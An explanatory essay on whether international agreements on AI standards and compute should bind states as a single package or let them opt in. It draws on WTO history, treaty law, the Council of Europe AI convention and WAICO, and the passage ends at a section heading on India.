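# Opt-in or single-package design for international agreements on AI standards and compute

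## What it means to join an agreement in stages or all at once

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments make commitments to one another about how people build, test and use AI systems. Most proposals concern either standards, meaning common methods for building and testing the systems, or compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run them and the amount of calculation involved. Governments negotiating on either subject must decide who has to join and whether a state may take on some duties now and others later.

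In a single package, a state accepts all parts of an agreement or none. The World Trade Organization (WTO) calls this a "single undertaking". A plurilateral agreement is made by some members of a wider group of states and binds only those that accept it. The strict definition in *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* requires more than two parties but fewer than all WTO members. AI agreements are few and recent, so most of the evidence on these designs comes from trade and environmental treaties, whose legal forms can be applied to AI more safely than their results.

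The WTO combines the two designs. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, concluded in Marrakesh in 1994, the main trade agreements bind every member. A separate annex contains plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that accepted them. These originally covered civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and beef.

Trade negotiators also use "single undertaking" to mean a bargaining rule. For the Doha Round, the global trade talks that opened in 2001, the WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* gives the rule as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The talks were meant to produce a package of about 20 subjects that each country would sign with a single signature, according to the WTO booklet *Round Texts and related documents*. But governments could bargain under that rule and still produce a treaty that lets states choose among its parts,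 so questions of membership depend on the final treaty rather than on how it was negotiated.

### Three choices that the debate merges

Arguments about packages and opt-ins tend to conflate which states join, which duties each state accepts, and when each duty begins. The Hinrich Foundation's *What is variable geometry in the context of international trade governance?*, for instance, uses "variable geometry" for both agreements among a subset of WTO members and sector-by-sector opt-ins, though it distinguishes them from longer timelines within common rules.

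In this hypothetical example, thirty states draft an agreement with three duties. Each member must make its AI developers test their most capable models by a common method before release. It must report serious AI accidents and misuse to the other members within thirty days. It must also report every training run on its territory above an agreed amount of computation. The duties are worded the same in every row of the table, and only the clauses on joining and timing change.

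| Design | Which states join | Which duties a member accepts | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single package | All thirty, if the drafters succeed; a state that rejects one duty stays out | All three | On the same day for everyone |
| Open opt-in agreement | Twelve at first, then any state that meets the published terms | All three, unless the text allows a choice | When each state joins |
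| Closed club | Twelve at first, then whomever the members admit | All three, unless the text allows a choice | When each state joins |
| Package with phased duties | All thirty | All three | Incident reporting at once, testing in year three, compute reporting once help has arrived |

An open opt-in agreement is a plurilateral agreement that any state may join later on published terms; in a closed club, the existing members choose who may enter. Both can lead to staged membership, in which states join at different times. Neither term specifies which duties a member must accept. The twelve founders in the table have each accepted all three duties, so for them the text works as a package, and a thirteenth state that wants only incident reporting cannot join. To let states choose among duties, drafters have to split the text into separate agreements or add a clause that allows a member to accept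 one chapter at a time. The package is the default under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the general rules for treaties, because a state's consent to part of a treaty takes effect only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree.

The default rule on membership is closer to the club. If an agreement has no clause on later joiners, and the negotiators reached no understanding about them, a new state can join only if all the parties agree. Negotiators who want an open agreement therefore have to write that into the text. Entry to the WTO is between open and closed. Any state may apply, but it must negotiate its terms with the organisation, and two-thirds of the members must approve them. A state that is admitted joins a package of agreements.

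Under phased duties, all members join at once, but some of a member's duties begin later, either on a set date or once it has received help. This mainly helps capacity-limited countries, which lack the money, specialist staff, laboratories or compute to negotiate or carry out an agreement unaided. According to the WTO's *What we stand for*, WTO agreements give developing economies transition periods, and the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which covers customs procedures, adds practical support. An AI agreement could use a similar clause, though an AI testing laboratory needs different kinds of help from a customs office.

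Delaying an obligation is different from reducing it. The WTO's founding agreement reduces the obligations of the least-developed countries by requiring commitments only so far as their needs and administrative capabilities allow. If obligations are delayed, drafters also have to decide when the delay period begins. A government that accepted the WTO agreement late had to carry out its staged obligations as if it had accepted on the day the agreement entered into force, so it had less time than the others. Under the same rule, a state that joined the invented agreement in year three would have to begin testing immediately.

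### The legal steps of joining

A state that helped to negotiate a treaty usually joins it in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it intends to proceed and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, which is how it consents to be bound. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the interval gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Most states that join an opt-in agreement late do so by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but is used for a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed.

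Ratification has little effect until the treaty enters into force. The entry-into-force threshold is the number or kind of states that must accept an agreement before it binds anyone. If negotiators set no threshold, the Vienna Convention by default requires every negotiating state to consent, so any one of the thirty could hold up the rest. Multilateral treaties commonly set a number instead, and some also require certain kinds of states to be among those that consent. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the Trade Facilitation Agreement entered into force in 2017 after two-thirds of the WTO's members had ratified it. The invented agreement might wait for fifteen states, including those that host the largest data centres. Such a threshold gives an opt-in agreement some of the assurance of a package, because no state has to perform its duties until enough others have joined.

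Consensus is a decision rule that a treaty may or may not use. A WTO body decides by consensus when no member present formally objects, so a member that is silent or absent does not block a decision. At an ordinary treaty conference, by contrast, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text unless they choose another rule. Consensus is most demanding when combined with a single package, because any one country can then conceivably block everything, as the Cato Institute (2023), a Washington think tank, observed of the trade rounds. Consensus can also restrain opt-in agreements. To add a new plurilateral agreement to the WTO's annex, its parties need the consensus of all WTO members, including those it would not bind.

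A state that accepts most of a treaty may try to enter a reservation, a declaration that certain provisions will not apply to it or will apply in altered form. The treaty may prohibit reservations, and even if it does not, a reservation may not conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are also reciprocal. If one member exempts itself from compute reporting, another member that accepts the exemption owes it no compute reports in return. With enough reservations, a single package becomes an opt-in agreement. The WTO's founders allowed no reservations to the founding agreement and only specified ones to the trade agreements under it.

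Governments that can agree on aims but not yet on duties can also use a framework convention, a treaty that sets general objectives and leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols. The standard example, given in the United Nations guide, is the 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer, which was followed by the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the substances that deplete it. An optional protocol is similar, but negotiators usually adopt it on the same day as the main treaty. States ratify it separately, and those that do take on further obligations among themselves, in what the guide calls a "two-tier system". In the invented case, all thirty states could join a framework convention on AI safety, twenty could accept a protocol on incident reporting, and nine could accept one on compute. This legal form can be used for subjects other than ozone, but it does not ensure that states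 would accept the AI protocols.

### What a standards agreement could contain

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed characteristics or methods. An AI standard might list the steps for testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Standards are voluntary until a government makes them a legal requirement, which trade lawyers call a technical regulation.

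An agreement can encourage governments to use common standards without setting those standards itself. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Rules that pursue such an aim and follow the standard are presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can rebut that presumption.

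A common standard saves a developer little if every country insists on doing its own checks. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. Under mutual recognition, each member accepts results from the others' testing bodies. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to accept foreign results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. It also encourages them to negotiate recognition agreements. Acceptance therefore depends largely on whether one government trusts another's testers, and the agreement treats accreditation against international guides as evidence of competence.

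*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) found that the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had begun setting AI standards, but that there was little implementation support, oversight or certification. The trade agreement on technical barriers is also an imperfect precedent because it covers products. It suits a medical device containing AI better than a model that customers use over the internet, which may legally count as a service.

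### What a compute agreement could contain

Compute depends on hardware that officials can count. A typical agreement would begin with a compute threshold, an amount of calculation or hardware above which a duty applies. For example, a developer might have to report any planned training run above the threshold to its government, which would inform the other members. Chip tracking would add a register of advanced chips and their owners, so that officials could compare what a state reports with what it has bought. Inspection would go further by letting foreign or international officials examine records or hardware at a data centre. A stricter agreement could cap the size of training runs.

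Ho and colleagues treated setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as compute as separate functions. The only existing effort they listed under controlling inputs was export controls, through which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those are restrictions that suppliers imposed on a buyer, not an agreement that the buyer joined. They expected monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides.

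Compute thresholds also become outdated. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years, which would be a hundredfold in four. Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach a fixed threshold, and better algorithms let them achieve the same capability with less compute than the threshold. Members will therefore want to amend the threshold, and they will have to choose again between requiring everyone to accept the change and letting each member opt in. By default under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. A state that joins afterwards becomes a party to the amended treaty, but the unamended treaty governs its relations with parties that did not accept the amendment. After two amendments, members of a single-package agreement could be working with three different thresholds.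 The WTO agreement includes a safeguard against this. When an amendment changes members' rights and obligations, three-quarters of the members can decide that a government that fails to accept it by a deadline may leave, or may stay only with the consent of the WTO's ministerial conference.

### Why states join standards more readily than limits

Standards usually become more valuable as more states use them. If ten states each require their own test, a developer that sells in all of them must test its model ten times. With a common method and mutual recognition, it tests only once. If an eleventh state joins, those developers avoid another test, and its own developers gain access to the other ten markets. A state that stays out may also lose access to AI products because, as Ho and colleagues point out, developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.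 States will still disagree over whose standard to adopt, but once one is widely used, other states have a reason to join.

Limits on compute create the opposite incentive. A state that caps its training runs restricts its own AI development, while the added safety benefits every state. States that stay out can therefore free-ride, which means they benefit from other states' compliance without limiting their own training. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation already cite national competitiveness, and they counted getting states to participate among the main difficulties for an international body that sets and monitors AI rules.

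Trade law may increase the temptation to stay outside an agreement. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a government must extend to all World Trade Organization (WTO) members any advantage that it gives to one. In an example from the Hinrich Foundation (2017), if South Korea charges a five per cent duty on mobile phones, it must charge the same on phones from every WTO member. If the parties to a compute agreement rewarded one another with lower tariffs on chips, they would have to offer the same tariffs to WTO members outside the agreement, unless an exception applied. Those members would then receive the reward without taking on the agreement's obligations. Rewards outside trade law, such as time on a shared computing centre, would not raise this problem.

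The dividing line does not fall neatly between agreements on standards and agreements on compute. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, places policy coordination in one category and the enforcement of "standards or restrictions" in another. In the invented agreement, the common testing method is a standard that improves with every user, but the duty to finish testing before release delays a developer while a rival abroad need not wait. Compute reporting reveals a state's capacity to other governments but does not limit it. The same negotiators might reasonably open the testing method to any state that wants it and set a high entry-into-force threshold for the duty to delay a release.

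## How existing AI agreements admit states

The two main treaties on AI take opposite approaches to admitting new members. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention's parties accept legal duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and control which other states may join. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states agreed to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO aims to widen access to AI, and China invites more countries to join it.

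Governments have also made looser arrangements. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to protect the supply chains that AI depends on. States attending AI summits have endorsed joint declarations, and the United Nations (UN) has set up a dialogue and a scientific panel. The United States and China have discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

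None of these agreements is known to be a binding single package on AI standards or compute. The convention is binding but sets no technical standards or compute limits. WAICO's functions include standards, though official summaries of its founding treaty mention no duty to adopt them. The San Francisco Declaration concerns the supply of hardware and does not limit how much of it signatories can use.

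| Instrument | How a state enters | What it takes on | Who was in by late 2026 | Who was out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that helped to draft it may sign; others need an invitation that all parties support | Legal duties on rights, remedies and risk assessment | 20 states and the EU had signed; only the EU had ratified | China, India and Russia, among others |
| WAICO | Founders signed the treaty; China invites more states | Cooperation on access, skills and standards | 38 founding members; China and Russia had approved the treaty | All G7 and EU states, judging by the 37 members named |
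| San Francisco Declaration | Signatories all belong to a US-led initiative | Joint action against theft and smuggling; protection of infrastructure | Ten states | China and all EU states |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | UN membership is enough for the dialogue | Discussion and scientific advice | Open to all UN members | No UN member |
| Summit and joint declarations | A government adds its name | Political commitments | Differs by declaration | Differs by declaration |
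| US–China incident channel | The two governments negotiate it | Warnings of serious incidents, once it works | Two states | Every other state |

### Who may join

How easily a state can join the convention depends on its role in the drafting. Under the final clauses (Council of Europe, 2024), the Council's own members, the EU and the non-members that took part in the drafting may all sign. The Council of Europe lists eleven such non-members: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The list includes no African country and omits China and India.

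Every other state has to wait for an invitation. The Council's Committee of Ministers can issue one only after the convention has entered into force, and only if all the parties agree. Brazil or Kenya therefore could not have joined in the autumn of 2026, even if its government had been willing to accept every duty. The rule also gives each early party a veto over states that want to join later. The convention is therefore a closed club, though an unusually large number of states could be founders. Its rule for outsiders is close to the default in treaty law.

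WAICO's promoters describe much easier entry. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, read the proposed design as open to any sovereign state, with no test of its values or political system. They contrasted this with the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020 on the basis of human rights and shared democratic values. However, they wrote before the treaty was signed and relied on Chinese statements about what the organisation would be.

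China was willing to add members quickly. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, two weeks after the ceremony, and China counts them as founding members too. But being invited by the host is different from having a right to join on published terms. The official announcements contain no rule for states that apply after the founding period, such as whether existing members vote on applicants or whether one member can block them. Until that rule is clear, calling WAICO an open opt-in agreement means relying on China's description of it.

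So far, states have joined the San Francisco Declaration through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to strengthen technology supply chains. VOA (2026), a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that all ten signatories participate in the initiative. Representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. The group has since grown, as India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which VOA does not name among the founders, signed the new declaration. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. The US State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country. Even so, a group that grows through one government's initiative is closer to a closed club than to an agreement with open accession.

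The UN has no comparable entry requirement. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in 2025, and every member state may take part in the dialogue without ratifying anything. The panel's forty members, by contrast, are experts who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. Declarations are also easy to join. A government usually just has its name added to the list of endorsers, as with the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in India. The Finnish-led statement of September 2026 also remains open to further endorsement.

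### What members accept

Parties to the Council of Europe convention must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. They must also give people a way to contest what a system does. For example, if a public office uses AI to refuse someone a benefit, that person should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and complain to a competent authority. People must be told when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems repeatedly, act on what they find, and be able to ban or suspend particular uses. Unlike the ozone convention of 1985, the convention therefore imposes substantial duties before anyone has negotiated a protocol.

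These duties cover public authorities and the companies that act for them. For the rest of the private sector, each party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take other measures that serve the same purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations about this choice. Norway said on signing that it would apply the obligations to private actors, while Ukraine said it would take other measures. When the EU ratified, it said it would apply the obligations to businesses that sell or use AI in the Union by enforcing its AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. A change to that regulation could therefore alter how the EU carries out the treaty.

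The convention requires every party to address the risks that private AI creates, but lets each party choose how. It also rules out reservations, except one for federal states, so a party cannot opt out of a chapter it dislikes. The convention is therefore a single package in form, with some freedom inside one clause.

That freedom suits a treaty about rights better than one about testing. If one member of a standards agreement required its developers to use the common test and another took "other measures" that it considered equivalent, the first would have little reason to accept the second's results. Developers would then lose the saving that mutual recognition is meant to bring.

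For compute, the convention's exemptions matter more than its duties. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research and development only if testing an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because developers train models before releasing them, much of that work would probably count as research. A state could therefore comply fully with the convention without reporting any training run, whatever its size.

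WAICO's functions relate more closely to standards. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a regional body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, listed harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software among them. Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, which summarises Kazakhstan's plans to sign, adds common approaches to governance and safe development, and says the organisation is limited to civilian uses. Both treaties therefore leave out military AI, although it gives governments some of their strongest reasons to distrust one another's computing capacity.

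WAICO is tasked with harmonising standards, but these summaries mention no obligation for members to base their regulations on the results. The WTO agreement on technical barriers generally imposes such an obligation for products. Whether WAICO could create a similar duty later depends on who may vote and whether decisions bind members that disagree. Guey and colleagues noted in June that the organisation's funding and decision-making were still undefined.

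The San Francisco Declaration addresses the supply of compute. According to VOA, its framework covers sensitive technology, including the materials and components needed to make it, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. This is closer to the chip export controls described earlier than to a compute threshold. It may make advanced hardware harder for outsiders to obtain, but it does not require members to limit or report their own use of it.

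The US–China talks are the closest in subject matter to the invented thirty-state agreement, which included duties to report incidents and to test models by a common method. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed an emergency mechanism with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. In November, Bessent said the two governments would work out ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. On the eve of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, VOA reported that the mechanism was not yet operating and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. The two governments, which host many of the leading AI developers, were discussing duties that no wider treaty contains but had not yet put any of them into practice.

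### Many signatures and few ratifications

The Council of Europe convention is weaker than its signature count suggests. Ten signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed on the first day. By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed twenty states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after the convention opened for signature. The convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified, at least three of them Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more ratifications were necessary, including at least three from member states.

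The EU's single ratification nevertheless covers a large area, because the Union declared that the convention would apply wherever its own treaties do. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately. Of the 19 Council members outside the EU, 15 have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Eleven non-members gained the right to sign by helping to write the text, but six of them, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru, have not done so.

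WAICO gathered signatures faster. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported 29 signatories on 16 July in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The full list, published by the Russian outlet 360.ru in *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*, includes ten African states as well as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and Serbia. *Waico*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, noted that it included no G7 or EU members. Eight governments signed at the end of July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam.

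Those two notices bring the number of signatories to 37. By November the official figure was 38. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives the same figure and reports that China's legislature was the first to approve the treaty. Russia's government followed with a decree that took effect on 26 November, but its acceptance does not settle whether the organisation exists in law. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives that date for both the decree and the treaty itself, but mentions no entry-into-force threshold that would explain the treaty's date.

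China approved the WAICO treaty within four months, while the first ratification of the European treaty took twenty. This difference is weak evidence about open and closed designs, because China sponsors and hosts WAICO, and setting up an organisation for cooperation probably requires fewer changes to domestic law than guaranteeing people a remedy against automated decisions. A fairer comparison will be possible when governments with less at stake in either project decide whether to ratify.

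The memberships barely overlap. Of the 37 states named as WAICO signatories, only Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention, and none has signed the San Francisco Declaration. Four of the declaration's ten signatories (Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have also signed the convention. If EU members count through the Union's signature, about ninety states have signed at least one of the three texts. Roughly a hundred other UN members have signed none, and their main ways to take part are the UN bodies and the open declarations.

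### Whether wider membership brings weaker duties

Guey and colleagues tried to measure how AI bodies differ. They selected fifteen prominent instruments and coded each from public documents. Membership breadth runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. A score for formalisation runs from 0 to 5, depending on how many of these a body has: a published charter, its own secretariat, a budget, rules for voting and a settled membership. The researchers also scored how strongly each instrument emphasises certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of them:

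orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score on this index means that a body is concerned mainly with rights and safety. The Council of Europe convention scored −1.5 on the index and 0.40 for breadth. The UN dialogue and panel scored 0 on the index and WAICO scored +2.0, all with a breadth of 1. The researchers concluded that only WAICO and a Chinese declaration of 2023 combined universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. That conclusion depends on the cutoff they chose, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scored +1.0, half a point below the Chinese declaration.

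Their table can also help test whether broad bodies are weaker. The four instruments with universal membership average 2.0 out of 5 for formalisation, and the four that select members by shared values average 3.5. Across all fifteen instruments, the correlation between breadth and formalisation is about −0.35, a weak tendency for broader bodies to be less formalised. Much of this correlation depends on a few cases. The EU's AI Act has the highest formalisation score, but it is legislation for a union of states, not an agreement that other governments can join. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.27. A signed treaty and a list of members would also raise WAICO's score, which was 1 in June, and weaken the correlation further.

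Formalisation is an imperfect measure of members' obligations, because a body can have a well-staffed secretariat and require almost nothing of its members. The Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe convention both scored 4, but only the convention is a treaty with legal obligations.

There is a somewhat clearer link between restricted entry and binding rules. In the June sample, the only two instruments that impose binding rules on how people use AI, the convention and the AI Act, both restrict entry. But the BRICS statement on AI and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits also came from limited groups and create no legal duties, so keeping a group small evidently does not produce strong commitments by itself. These cases also do not show whether restricting entry leads to demanding rules or the reverse, since governments that already want such rules may choose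 like-minded partners for that reason.

Binding agreements on other subjects can attract larger groups. By June 2026, 73 WTO members supported the text of an agreement on electronic commerce, according to eTrade for all, though the WTO had not yet decided whether to add it to its legal framework. Online trade rules offer participants an immediate commercial benefit, so this support is weak evidence of how many states would accept limits on compute.

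Guey and colleagues acknowledged several limits to the coding. They had not tested whether independent coders would reach the same scores, and they chose the two axes in advance instead of deriving them from the data. Their fifteen cases are a small part of a field in which an earlier inventory found more than a hundred bodies. The comparison is also uneven because they judged WAICO by its sponsor's stated intentions and several rivals by negotiated legal texts, in which governments had already compromised. Their measure of breadth records who may join rather than who has joined, so WAICO received the maximum although its 38 founding members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership.

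The researchers made three testable predictions. They expected WAICO's members to be mainly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and the signatures of July 2026 support this. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and the near-absence of shared signatories with the Council of Europe convention is indirect evidence for this. Finally, they expected the founding treaty to impose no political condition on entry. China's announcements mention none beyond the purposes of the UN Charter, but the terms for later applicants will matter more than how the founders were admitted.

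## The case for one package that binds every member

No AI agreement yet binds every state to the same set of demanding duties, so the case for one rests mainly on experience in trade. The WTO's founding agreements were a single package in 1994, and India and other developing countries still defend that approach there. They say a package lets a state accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another. It stops powerful states from taking only the rules that suit them, and it keeps all members under the same rules instead of dividing them into an inner group and the rest. If the package needs everyone's agreement, even the weakest state can veto it.

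Julio Lacarte Muró, a Uruguayan ambassador who chaired a negotiating group in the talks that led to the WTO, wanted countries to negotiate several subjects at once so that they could offset concessions in one area with gains in another. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati praised the result for giving world trade a single set of rules, with exceptions largely limited to transition periods for developing countries. Patel (2003), in *Single Undertaking*, cited both men but concluded that the talks had ended with an "all or nothing" imposition on developing countries.

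### Trading a loss for a gain

Negotiators call trading concessions across subjects "issue linkage". Suppose a rich state, N, and a poor state, S, are discussing two AI proposals. Under a standards duty, each state would require AI products sold in its territory to pass a common test. N's developers would find it easier to sell in S, while S would have to hire and train inspectors. Under a compute-access fund, N would pay for computing time for researchers in S. The invented scores below show the net benefit each government expects.

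| Proposal | Rich state N | Poor state S |
|---|---|---|
| Standards duty alone | +6 | −2 |
| Compute-access fund alone | −4 | +5 |
| Both | +2 | +3 |
| Both, plus a third demand | −3 | +7 |

If the two proposals are decided separately, S rejects the standards duty and N rejects the fund, so neither passes. As a package, both governments have a reason to sign: N gains 6 from the standards duty and loses 4 from the fund, for a net gain of 2, while S loses 2 and gains 5, for a net gain of 3. An opt-in agreement with separate chapters would fail here because N would join only the standards chapter and S only the fund chapter.

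Now suppose that S also demands the technical details of the most capable models built in N. Sharing them is worth −5 to N and +4 to S, so N's total falls to 2 − 5 = −3. N walks out, and S loses the +3 it could have had. S could save the deal by dropping the demand, but it may hold out in the hope of a better offer. Each added subject creates another possible trade and another way for some state's total to fall below zero.

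Linkage is a reason to tie duties together, but it does not by itself require every state to join. N and S, or a club of twelve, could sign this bargain without the other states. The case for universal membership therefore depends more on the claims about power, equal status and the veto.

### The bargain that created the WTO

The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986 and created the WTO, is the best-known bargain of this kind. According to Ostry's *The Uruguay Round North–South Grand Bargain* (2009), developing countries had previously negotiated mainly for access to rich countries' markets without offering equivalent access in return. In the Uruguay Round, rich countries lowered import barriers, particularly on textiles and farm products, and developing countries adopted new domestic rules in areas such as services and intellectual property.

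*The Unbalanced Uruguay Round Outcome* argues that this exchange was lopsided. Lower import barriers benefit the country that lowers them as well as its trading partners, whereas the new domestic rules were expensive to introduce and could leave the countries that adopted them worse off. In the example, N gained from both the standards duty and its own concession.

The meaning of "single undertaking" changed during the Uruguay Round. In 1986 ministers applied the term to the launch, conduct and implementation of the negotiations, but allowed early agreements to take effect before the talks ended. Patel found that by the end of the round it had come to mean that every result applied to every country. A government that ratified the WTO agreement also accepted 17 trade agreements, according to Wolfe's *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (2008).

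Wolfe reported competing explanations for the rule. One is that it was a way around a demand by ten countries, led by Brazil and India, to keep services out of the main talks. Another is that US negotiators turned to it in 1990 to avoid the free-riding that had followed the previous round, when countries could choose among optional codes.

*The WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries* (Finger, 2000) suggests that rich countries' negotiators might have wanted only about 20 developing countries to accept the new rules on customs valuation or intellectual property, but an all-or-nothing agreement let them insist that all developing countries accept. Developing countries attached great diplomatic value to WTO membership, and many did not consider the obligations carefully. The package did prevent states from picking and choosing among the rules, but in this case mainly the weaker states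 lost that choice.

The two sides also received their benefits at different times. Most developing countries had to apply the intellectual property rules by January 2000, and the least-developed countries by 2006. Rich countries had until 2005 to abolish their textile quotas, and governments had not yet negotiated freer farm trade when Finger wrote. An AI package could have the same fault if S had to begin testing in the first year and the compute fund opened only in the sixth.

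Wolfe viewed the package more favourably. He argued that because governments had to judge it as a whole, one unwelcome element could not easily defeat it, and each government eventually decided that the offer was good enough. He also thought the WTO was less uniform than it appears, because special treatment for developing countries means that obligations differ considerably, and members carry them out very unevenly.

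### What the duties cost poor countries

Finger and Schuler treated compliance with the new rules as an investment in *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments*. A minister can cut a tariff with a signature, but customs reform requires equipment, training and new procedures. Finger and Schuler reviewed World Bank projects in customs reform, intellectual property, and food safety and animal and plant health to learn what the work cost, what problems developing countries faced, and whether the WTO agreements had identified those problems and prescribed suitable remedies.

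According to Finger's account of the review, Argentina spent more than $80 million on plant and animal health so that rich countries would accept its meat, fruit and vegetables, Hungary spent over $40 million on cleaner slaughterhouses alone, and Mexico spent over $30 million on intellectual property laws and enforcement. Customs reform had about 16 elements, and each could cost more than $2.5 million. Finger put the total at $150 million for three of the six agreements that required changes to domestic regulation. That exceeded the annual development budget of eight of the twelve least-developed countries for which he and Schuler could find a figure.

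Finger called these costs a first approximation, and he did not measure the $150 million in any one poor country. He did not show the addition, but Argentina's $80 million, Mexico's $30 million and 16 customs elements at $2.5 million each add up to exactly that. All the projects were in more advanced developing countries. Finger warned that countries starting from a lower level might pay more, though a small country might need fewer laboratories and slaughterhouses than Argentina. None of the food and health projects listed WTO compliance as an objective, so governments would probably have spent some of the money anyway. The total leaves out benefits such as Argentina's extra exports.

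Finger has stronger evidence that the remedies did not fit the problems. The customs agreement dealt with how officials value goods, while some border posts had no electricity or telephones. He judged that compliance might be a good investment for about 20 of the WTO's 109 developing and transition members. The other 80 or 90 were already breaking the rules at the start of 2000. He thought they would do better to spend the money on basic education, although he gave no rates of return. A package can thus bind every member in law while most fail to comply.

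Rich countries had promised technical help, but only the duties were binding. In the worked example, if S believes that N will pay into the fund with probability *p*, its expected gain is −2 + 5*p*, so S should sign only if it thinks the chance of payment is better than 40 per cent. Drafters could reduce the risk by making the fund as binding as the standards duty, or by starting S's duties only when help arrives. The dollar amounts from the 1990s do not carry over to AI, but a government without testing staff or laboratories would face the same choice between compliance and other public spending.

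### Why the same rule was harder to use in the Doha Round

The Doha Round's single undertaking included more than the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Wolfe explained that negotiators also had to work on all subjects at once, and that no new rule would bind one member before it bound them all. Ministers missed their planned finish date of 1 January 2005, and Aggarwal, Aiyar and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Difficult Ministerial* that the failure to conclude major negotiations had undermined confidence in the WTO.

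Members did try to make the package smaller. The European Union and others wanted rules on investment, competition policy and government procurement, as well as on customs and other trade procedures. In 2004 the WTO's General Council dropped all of these subjects except trade procedures (Kanth, *Trade*, 2025, written for the advocacy group Third World Network). This was like S withdrawing its third demand, but the remaining subjects, including agriculture, were still difficult enough to prevent a deal.

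The single undertaking was not the only obstacle. Wolfe noted that others blamed the US president's lack of authority to get a deal through Congress, or economic changes that had altered the main participants' interests. He argued that the WTO needed the rule to succeed as long as its members expected concessions and benefits to balance across the whole trading relationship rather than within each deal.

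Governments had also completed the Uruguay Round under a version of the same rule, but countries had more to lose by refusing then. In 1994 a country that rejected the package would have stayed outside the new organisation. In the Doha Round, each of the 151 members that Wolfe counted would keep its existing rights if the talks failed. A package for AI would face the same problem as Doha unless members gained something valuable that outside states could not get, such as access to compute.

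### India's refusal to let others go ahead

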